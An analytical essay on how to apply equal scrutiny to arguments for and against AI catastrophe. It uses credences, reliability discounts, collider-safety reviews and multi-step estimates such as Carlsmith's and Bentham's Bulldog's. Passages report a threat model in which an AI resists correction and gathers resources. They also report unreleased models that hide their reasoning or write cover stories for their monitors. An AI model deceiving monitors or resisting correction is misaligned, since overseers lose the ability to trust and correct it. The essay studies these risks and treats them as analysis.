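# Applying the same doubts to arguments for AI catastrophe and arguments for AI safety

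## The claims in dispute and the terms needed to weigh them

The debate over AI risk concerns what will happen to humanity if artificial intelligence (AI) matches or outdoes people at most kinds of mental work. Its gravest question is how likely an AI catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Some of the field's best-known researchers think a catastrophe could come within a few years. Skeptics, many of whom think AI very useful, give it a low probability, often because they find the argument for catastrophe long, speculative and strange. People who expect advanced AI to be safe, easy to control or slow to arrive are also predicting something nobody has seen. How long and speculative are their arguments, and are both kinds of prediction judged by the same standard?

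Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential risk" for extinction. The physicist Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also applies the term to events that might "only" kill hundreds of millions of people. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at virtually any mental task.) A probability estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it says which event it refers to.

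### Three claims and who holds them

Paul Christiano prominently defends the claim that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in autumn 2026, he said that if laboratories build as fast as they can, an AI takeover becomes something like a coin flip, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported. Myle's *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* gives the period as three years and defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and humans can no longer intervene, shut them down or correct course. A takeover in this sense would not necessarily kill anybody.

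In September Christiano had put catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. The 50% figure from two months later is conditional on nobody slowing the laboratories down, while the September figure, as reported, has no such condition, so the two should not be read as a rise from 15% to 50%. He expects the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Strictly, though, "probably" is a little stronger than an even chance that depends on a condition.

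The usual argument behind such figures has several versions. Swoboda and colleagues set out the one in which a system pursues goals of its own. In this version, people cannot state exactly what they want from a machine, much as King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it achieve that goal. A machine that improves itself may quickly surpass human ability. When people try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is clever enough to win. A separate argument concerns people who misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power such systems would give to whoever wields it, human or machine, and that many people reject the whole risk because they find the rogue machine implausible.

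Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, comes close to claiming that advanced AI will be easy to align or control. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In an April 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She also called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", without giving a number. She does not say that alignment is easy or describe a technique for it. If she is right, however, much of the problem would disappear, because a sufficiently intelligent system would care about human values. According to Myle, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, holds the opposite view, that intelligence and human-compatible goals are separate problems. Both views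 concern a kind of system that nobody has yet built.

The best-known statement of the claim that AI will arrive or spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" likens AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) still held the view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but said it is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a note that September, he predicted that even fully automating the tasks in most mental jobs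 would cause no sudden break, because people would keep the hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He calls this a default expectation and gives no percentage for it in the note.

The warning and the reassurance are both conditional. Christiano gives an even chance if the laboratories race, while Narayanan expects slow adjustment as long as the loop does not close. Narayanan says human control could break down if the loop closes fully.

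The three claims also overlap. AI could spread slowly and still end in catastrophe, or arrive suddenly and turn out well. A skeptic can think catastrophe unlikely without being sure of either reassuring claim, because moderate credence in each, together with the chance that superintelligence never comes, can make its probability low. Some of the dispute is only about pace. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change and, as his title suggests, agrees with his opponents about the direction.

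### Where AI stands in December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists them with a warning that the benchmark figures come from the vendors.

Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back stronger systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release these models. Her anonymous sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described systems that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The article also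 reported that no internal model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field. OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's conceded that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

US security agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Washington would let the government block dangerous models, and that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

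All this makes it hard to maintain the older objection that AI cannot do original intellectual work. The slow claim is harder to settle. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, guessed that perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from AI. Critics answer that each further gain in AI research takes more effort than the last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lays out both positions and adds that METR relied on data outsiders cannot see. Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster than before.

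### Credences, priors and odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. A prior is the credence someone has before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases, and where one exists, it is a good source for a prior. The reference class is the set of cases someone counts as similar.

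Odds express a credence as a ratio. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the ratio form makes it easy to change one's mind by the right amount:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose Ana is waiting for Ben at a café. He is twenty minutes late and has sent no message, so she wonders whether he has forgotten. Ben has forgotten two of their last twenty lunches, so Ana's prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. When he forgets, he is absent and silent at this point nine times in ten. When he has not forgotten, he is this late and silent only one time in ten. His lateness and silence are therefore nine times as likely if he has forgotten. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by nine gives 9 to 9, so Ana should now think there is a 50% chance that he has forgotten.

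Carla is waiting with Ana. She has never had lunch with Ben, so she bases her estimate on her own friends, who forget one lunch in a hundred. Her odds start at 1 to 99, and the same silence raises them to 9 to 99, or about 8%. Carla and Ana used the same rule on the same evidence but got different answers because they chose different reference classes. Ana's is plainly better here because it is Ben's own record.

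Some credences are conditional, like Christiano's. To use made-up numbers, somebody who gives catastrophe 50% if laboratories race and 10% if governments restrain them, and who thinks racing and restraint equally likely, has an overall credence of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30%. A credence in a claim also fixes the credence in its denial. Carla's 8% credence that Ben has forgotten means a 92% credence that he has not, and a skeptic who gives catastrophe 1% is 99% confident that it will not happen.

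Nobody has a record of similar past cases from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. According to Myle, Christiano himself has said that this kind of risk has no historical reference class and no model that yields settled ranges. The skeptic's 99% has the same problem. Counting past technologies, none of which has ended humanity, gives a very different prior from counting species that met a more capable competitor.

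### The complaint and the counter-complaint

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restated it as a chance "by 2030", which is a much stronger claim unless Hubinger meant the calendar decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them name a definite event and a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right, but this method is of limited use when the event is human extinction. Published estimates range from under 0.5%, which Harford takes from a panel of AI forecasters and which refers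 to AI killing about a billion people by 2030, to Christiano's figure of about 50%. Part of that range comes from people estimating different things.

The demand for data reflects a more general complaint that long speculative arguments deserve less trust than short ones with tested premises. The argument that begins with King Midas and ends with a machine that wins has several steps that could fail, and people can check few of them in advance. A listener who can't find a fault may still suspect one, and so move her credence back towards what it was before she heard the argument. Nielsen, who is persuaded that the risk is serious, concedes that much writing on it is bombastic and overconfident and sometimes confuses plausible fiction with fact.

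Others reply that reassurances have hidden steps too, and Nielsen examines several. "We will align the systems" assumes that militaries, open-source groups and everyone else able to build them will want the same guardrails, and that nobody will remove those guardrails. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. "We can turn them off" assumes that no powerful interest will have come to depend on them. "Institutions will adapt, as they always have" assumes that capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

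Some of these replies are weaker than others. Nielsen himself calls the appeal to institutions the best skeptical response because it has a record behind it. For each failure like leaded petrol or asbestos, he thinks there are thousands of innovations whose early problems society largely overcame. But that record cannot show whether the next case will move at the same speed.

Skeptical arguments have also had less testing. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, report that critics have mostly argued in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly work develops their position rigorously. One argument the paper reconstructs, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is doing today, does not bear on the probability of catastrophe. It could be true whether the chance of extinction were 1% or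 50%.

### Same method, same effort, same number

People who call for even treatment of the two sides may want any of three things, and they often slide between them.

People who ask for the same doubts on both sides may want the same method. A person who doubts the takeover argument because it has many steps should then also count the steps in "institutions will keep pace", and a person who dismisses Hubinger's 10% for lack of data should ask what data support 1%. People who follow the same rule can still reach different results, as Ana and Carla did when they reached 50% and 8%.

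People who call for equal scrutiny may want equal effort, measured in hours, referees or published replies. Swoboda and colleagues describe an imbalance in this kind of effort. Equal effort is not always sensible, because a car inspector with one free afternoon does better to check the brakes than the radio. But unequal effort distorts any count of mistakes. If critics spend a hundred hours on one argument and find ten faults, then spend an hour on its rival and find one, the difference mostly reflects how long they looked at each.

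Or they may want the same final number, with catastrophe and safety each at 50%. The first two demands don't imply this. If the arguments on both sides prove worthless, a person goes back to her prior, which could be 2% or 40%. Ignorance doesn't make 50% a neutral default either. Dividing the probability equally among the three claims would give each a third, but the claims overlap, so such a division makes no sense. Christiano's coin flip was an estimate of what happens if the laboratories race, not a neutral default.

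If a skeptic is asked to give extinction and ordinary life the same probability, he can answer that they are not equally likely. But he still has to explain how he reached his own estimate, by rules he would also accept if Christiano applied them.

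## How the chance of a flawed argument changes a probability

Probability theory can be used to work out how far the suspicion of a hidden flaw in an argument should change a listener's credence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) developed this method for reports on disasters that scientists calculate to be extremely unlikely. Suppose such a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is right. A reader who wants to know the chance of the catastrophe itself has to allow for the argument being wrong.

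### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so X can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

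P(X|A) is the report's figure for X. P(not A), the flaw probability, is the chance that the argument fails because of a false premise, a bad inference, a wrong model or a mistake. P(X|not A), the fallback probability, is the probability of X if the argument fails. The reliability discount is the change from the report's figure to P(X).

Ord and colleagues assign a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Together these give a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Claiming that the catastrophe is impossible would not remove this risk, because it only sets P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero.

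One in a thousand is a modest guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Retraction catches only serious flaws that somebody notices.

The less we trust an argument, the less it should move us from the probability we would have given without it, even if a mistake could as easily have made its figure too low as too high. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A bug in the program could have made that figure too low. But someone who knew nothing else about the election would have started at 50%, and the less she trusts the model, the less reason she has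 to move from 50%. Similarly, if a man reported that an angel had given him the same figure in a hallucination, nobody would accept it just because he was equally likely to have erred in either direction.

### Where arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of a scientific argument into the adequacy of its theory (T), the adequacy of the model built from that theory (M) and the correctness of the calculations (C):

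P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

They ask for "adequate" theories and models because a false theory can be good enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering.

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Calculations also go wrong, even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

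Arguments about AI contain little arithmetic, so most of the chance that they are flawed comes from their theory and model. Narayanan and Kapoor choose a model when they liken AI to electricity, as does anyone who likens it to King Midas's wish. Someone can reason correctly from either comparison and still reach a false conclusion because the comparison doesn't fit AI.

### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN collides protons. Before CERN switched it on in 2008, critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's management asked five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, to review the risk. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that there was "no basis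 for any conceivable threat". Their main evidence was that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. They calculated that these collisions already amounted to about a hundred thousand of the collider's planned programmes, without destroying the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this comparison and give further arguments for safety. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Theory predicts that such tiny black holes evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had yet detected. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, because the process that would strip it away relies on much the same physics as evaporation. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped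 inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, with visible results if they were dangerous. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take billions of years to do any harm or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each defence covers the case in which the one before it fails. That makes the whole argument much less likely to be flawed than any of its parts.

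*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal scholar's account, traces how physicists kept concluding that colliders were safe while their argument for it changed. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energy needed to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. In 2003 a CERN group based its safety case on Hawking radiation, and a year later a pioneer of that theory called it into question.

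Johnson thinks this could be a sign that they were defending a conclusion they had already reached. He quotes Ellis, who told a magazine in 2010 that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion". Ellis said this was because every new worry comes back to the cosmic-ray argument, which he thought settled the matter. On his account, the conclusion survived because it never depended on the arguments that failed. Johnson's history is good evidence that reassurances in this field often fail, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the collider would be if one failed.

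The conclusion also lost qualifications as people repeated it. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the astrophysical paper behind the 2008 report ultimately relied on eight white dwarf stars, yet a CERN committee later called the safety work "proof".

Some people feared that an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, would create "strange matter" able to convert the whole planet. An influential analysis by physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk figure. How much such a count can prove is a separate question. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The analysis relied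 on the Earth's survival, which is poor evidence of safety because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance that the safety argument is flawed were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and wanted more work done before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

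A physicist might answer that 0.15% is far too high. Ellis and colleagues note that under Einstein's theory of gravity the collider cannot make black holes at all, so a disaster would require several departures from known physics at once. The collider has since run without destroying anything, but this does little to show which estimate is right, because a risk of one in ten million would almost never lead to a disaster.

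The argument being doubted was a reassuring one, so allowing for the chance that it was flawed raised the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues mention that doubt about an argument also lowers a very high estimate, but they were concerned about people who felt too safe.

### The same discount in both directions

Consider a pessimistic argument for a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe and an optimistic argument for a 0.1% chance. Suppose that a person, having studied both, thinks each has a 30% chance of being flawed, and that her fallback is 5%:

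pessimistic: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 64.5%

optimistic: 0.001 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.57%

The numbers are invented, and each line considers only one argument. Someone who has heard both arguments must still combine them. The next table repeats the calculation with a fallback of 50% and adds a pessimist who is as confident as the optimist.

| Chance of catastrophe the argument supports | After the discount, fallback 5% | After the discount, fallback 50% |
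|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| 99.9% | 71.4% | 84.9% |

Raising the fallback from 5% to 50% adds 13.5 percentage points to every row. That increases the result for the 90% argument by about a fifth and the optimist's result almost tenfold. The optimist's own estimate hardly affects his result, because the 5% fallback supplies 1.5 of its 1.57 percentage points. If he had argued for one in a billion, his result would still be 1.5%.

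If each argument has a 30% chance of being flawed and the fallback probability of catastrophe is 50%, the equally confident optimist and pessimist each have a 15.1% chance of being wrong. If the fallback is 5%, the optimist's chance of being wrong falls to 1.6% and the pessimist's rises to 28.6%.

A skeptic who suspects a flaw in the argument for AI catastrophe and goes back to feeling safe is relying on the probability he would have given catastrophe without that argument. Suspecting a flaw can move him back only as far as that probability. If it is 5%, he needs to justify the reference class behind it, and a pessimist who falls back on 50% needs to do the same.

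### The cap on an argument's force

However low an argument for safety puts the risk, your overall estimate can't be lower than the chance that the argument is flawed times the risk you would assign if it were. Alexander says that if you are only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can cut your probability by a factor of a hundred at most. He was replying to people who had used cosmic rays to put the collider risk at figures like one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

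The odds form of the rule, which Ana used at the café, gives a similar limit if nobody ever finds a sound argument for a false conclusion and people find convincing but flawed arguments equally often for true and false conclusions. Suppose researchers look for arguments for a large number of true claims and an equal number of false ones. They find 100 convincing arguments for the true claims, 10 of them flawed, and 10 for the false claims, all flawed. A convincing argument is therefore ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true, so hearing one should multiply the odds by ten. In general, the multiplier is 1 divided by the share of convincing arguments for true claims that are flawed, so it is 100 for a share of 1% and only about 3 for 30%.

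Someone who starts with a 5% credence in catastrophe has odds of 19 to 1 on safety. A convincing reassurance of this quality raises those odds to 190 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.5%. To get from 5% to one in a million, she would need to multiply her original odds by about 50,000, which requires a kind of argument that goes wrong only once in 50,000 times.

A pessimistic argument of the same quality moves her odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to 10:19, a credence of about 34%. If she had instead put a 10% chance of a flaw straight into Ord's formula, with a sound argument making catastrophe certain, she would have got 90.5%. The results differ because 10% is the share of convincing arguments for *true* claims that are flawed. She started out thinking catastrophe unlikely, and every convincing argument for a false claim is flawed, so she should give this one about a 69% chance of being flawed.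 Putting 69% into the formula gives 34% again. For the reassuring argument, the chance of a flaw rises only from 10% to about 10.5%.

A skeptic with a low fallback can therefore suspect a pessimistic argument more than an equally well-made optimistic one without being inconsistent. At a 5% fallback, giving both arguments the same 30%, as the table does, favors the pessimistic one. But the extra suspicion comes entirely from his fallback, so he can't count it as a separate reason for thinking catastrophe unlikely.

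The cap changes if the assumptions fail. If it is harder to build a convincing case for something false, an argument can count for more. If people badly want a particular answer, they may find a convincing case for it whether or not it is true, so the case counts for little. Ord and colleagues expect a project's advocates to be biased towards finding it safe and its protesters towards finding it dangerous.

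Independent arguments can raise the cap. Two arguments with flaw shares of 10% together multiply the odds by 100, if a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found in *Too good to be true* that when the evidence shares a hidden failure, even surprisingly low rates of that failure make high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the tests that cryptographers use to check for prime numbers understated the error rate by a factor of up to 2<sup>80</sup>, roughly a million billion billion. Ten arguments that AI is safe would have the same weakness if they all assumed slow progress.

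A tiny probability can still be justified. Alexander gives Bob a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. Even if Alexander has misunderstood the lottery, he has no reason to think the mistake favours Bob, so his estimate stays at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it's harmless, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A skeptic could argue the same way about AI, but he would have to show that catastrophe is like Bob winning, one of a vast number of outcomes with nothing to favour it.

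### Objections

The most obvious objection is that flaw probabilities are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that they are unlikely to get accurate values but reply that crude ones are enough. This is convincing for a tiny risk figure. With the fallback still at 5%, the optimist's 0.1% becomes 0.6% if the flaw probability is 10% and 3% if it is 60%. Either way, the risk is at least several times what he claimed. The pessimist's 90% becomes 81.5% or 39%, so in his case the guess affects whether catastrophe is more likely than not. Retraction rates for medical papers don't settle what the flaw probability should be, because nobody has a comparable record for arguments about machines that don't exist yet.

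The fallback probability is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be.

An argument can fail in different ways. It may contain a slip that barely changes its result, or it may rest on a false premise without which the conclusion has no support. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw, but fixing it lowered the estimated risk. P(X|not A) is an average over all the ways of failing, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose that of the 30% flaw probability, 20 points are for slips that leave the figure about right and 10 are for fatal errors. With the 5% fallback, the pessimistic argument's probability then drops from 90% to 81.5%, and the optimistic argument's rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. If every flaw were fatal, they would move to 64.5% and about 1.6%. Anyone who quotes a flaw probability should say which kinds of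 flaw it counts.

Finding a flaw in an argument can also be evidence about its conclusion. If capable people keep failing to show that a system is safe, one possible explanation is that it isn't, so the fallback probability of catastrophe should be higher than the credence they started with. Similarly, a long run of failed attempts to show that the system is dangerous should lower the fallback.

Finally, the discount is itself an argument and might be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this and apply their method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still brings the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed. This reply is strong because the two figures are so far apart. Someone who gives the discount only an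 even chance of being right would lower the pessimist's 90% modestly, to about 77%, but would still raise the optimist's 0.1% eightfold.

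## Why the number of steps depends on how a claim is divided

Skeptics often lower their credence in AI catastrophe because the argument for it has many steps. Ord and colleagues similarly counted about 30 steps in an analysis of collider safety. More steps give an argument more places to fail, but the writer chooses how finely to divide it, so an argument for the same prediction can have two steps or ten. People can divide an argument for survival just as finely.

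### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and he puts a probability on each step of the argument that they will. Carlsmith is a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would do for them.

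| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
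| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Each probability assumes the premises above it, so he can multiply them, as Ord and colleagues did with theory, model and calculations. The product of all six is 5.1%, which he gives as about 5%. The multiplication rule is exact, so any mistake must be in the list of premises or in the probabilities.

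No premise has a probability below 40%, and four of the six are at 65% or more, but multiplied together they give 5%. Small errors in the same direction compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

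### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, thinks people should not estimate probabilities this way at all. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each.

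By late March Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put his chance at 75%. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. Silver's more likely error was to assume that a candidate strong enough to pass four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two.

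Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why people underestimate a claim's probability when they split it into stages. They don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the total.

An invented example shows how much the failure to update can matter. Suppose a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, and someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, 30%. Each thing, taken alone, therefore has a 60% chance of going wrong. Multiplying the five 60% chances together gives 8%, but the right answer is 30%, the average of 0.9<sup>5</sup> and 0.3<sup>5</sup>. Once four things have gone wrong, AI is almost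 certainly hard to control, so she should give the fifth about an 89% chance of going wrong, not 60%.

Carlsmith acknowledged all three problems in his report. He conceded that a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, for example if people built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought this might add a percentage point or two. But he also noted that it is easy to miss how much a claim requires when it isn't divided into steps. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, for instance, is still relying on powerful systems being built and escaping control. He made the same reply in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

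Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he hadn't been looking for reasons to say no. He wanted cryonics to work, chose in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached it. He still thinks writing out the steps makes people consider what could go wrong. His defence is reasonable, and two failures picked by a critic are weak evidence of how often the method fails.

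### Survival as the long chain

Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, divides survival into steps instead of ruin. He puts the chance that AI ruins humanity within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires researchers to solve the technical problem of alignment under time pressure, the team that builds the first human-level system to work well together, and the world to coordinate. On this view survival is conjunctive, meaning that it happens only if every part goes right, and ruin is disjunctive, because any one failure is enough to cause it.

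If survival had five requirements with a 60% chance each, multiplying those chances would give survival an 8% chance overall. The same calculation made catastrophe look unlikely earlier, and here too it assumes that the requirements are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of survival could again be 30%.

Soares acknowledges this. He calls his list a toy model and accepts that a good enough technical solution might make the other requirements unnecessary. He also accepts that the requirements are correlated, because they all depend on how competently humanity handles AI. He expects humanity to handle it badly, and cites the US government's response to COVID. He says his probability of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about this, however many problems he lists. So his 90% depends mostly on a single judgment about human competence, and someone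 who rejects that judgment has no reason to be persuaded by the length of the list.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a complaint similar to Soares's in his review of Carlsmith's report, *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He worried that dividing the risk into steps towards catastrophe may push readers towards low estimates. He would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

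Listing many ways to fail can make a probability estimate too high, just as listing many steps can make it too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* states the general objection. If several outcomes exclude each other, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances, so slight overestimates add up. If ten such routes to ruin each have a true chance of 3%, the total is 30%, but someone who gives each of them 6% gets 60%. People seldom do this sum openly. They say that the case for ruin is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

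Harms, a pessimist himself, shows how easily an argument that multiplies survival probabilities can go wrong. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about any particular year gives each one a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of extinction within the century is then 63%. At 99.9% a year, it would be under 10%, and few people have any basis for choosing between those two figures for the year 2093.

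Logic doesn't settle which side's argument has more steps. A commenter on Harms's *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that if catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, safety needs only one of them to go right. That is true, but Soares can argue in reverse that if safety needs many things to go right, catastrophe needs only one of them to go wrong. For Ben to come to lunch, he has to remember it, catch his train and find the café. For him to miss it by forgetting, it has to slip his mind, he has to ignore his calendar, and nobody can have reminded him. Both lists describe the same lunch, and Ana can't judge from the length of either whether to expect him.

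### The dispute over 2.6%

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. In a reply, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent that outcome. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The last column below shows the results of multiplying his figures.

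| What prevents catastrophe | Chance if nothing above it has | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Roughly today's training methods make them safe enough | 70% | 63% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 18.9% |
| People shut the systems down after a near miss | 60% | 4.9% |
| The systems turn out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 0.6% |
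| Nothing | | 2.6% |

His 2.6% covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his total for AI catastrophe is around 10%. He calls a 2.6% risk insane and wants the world to do far more about it.

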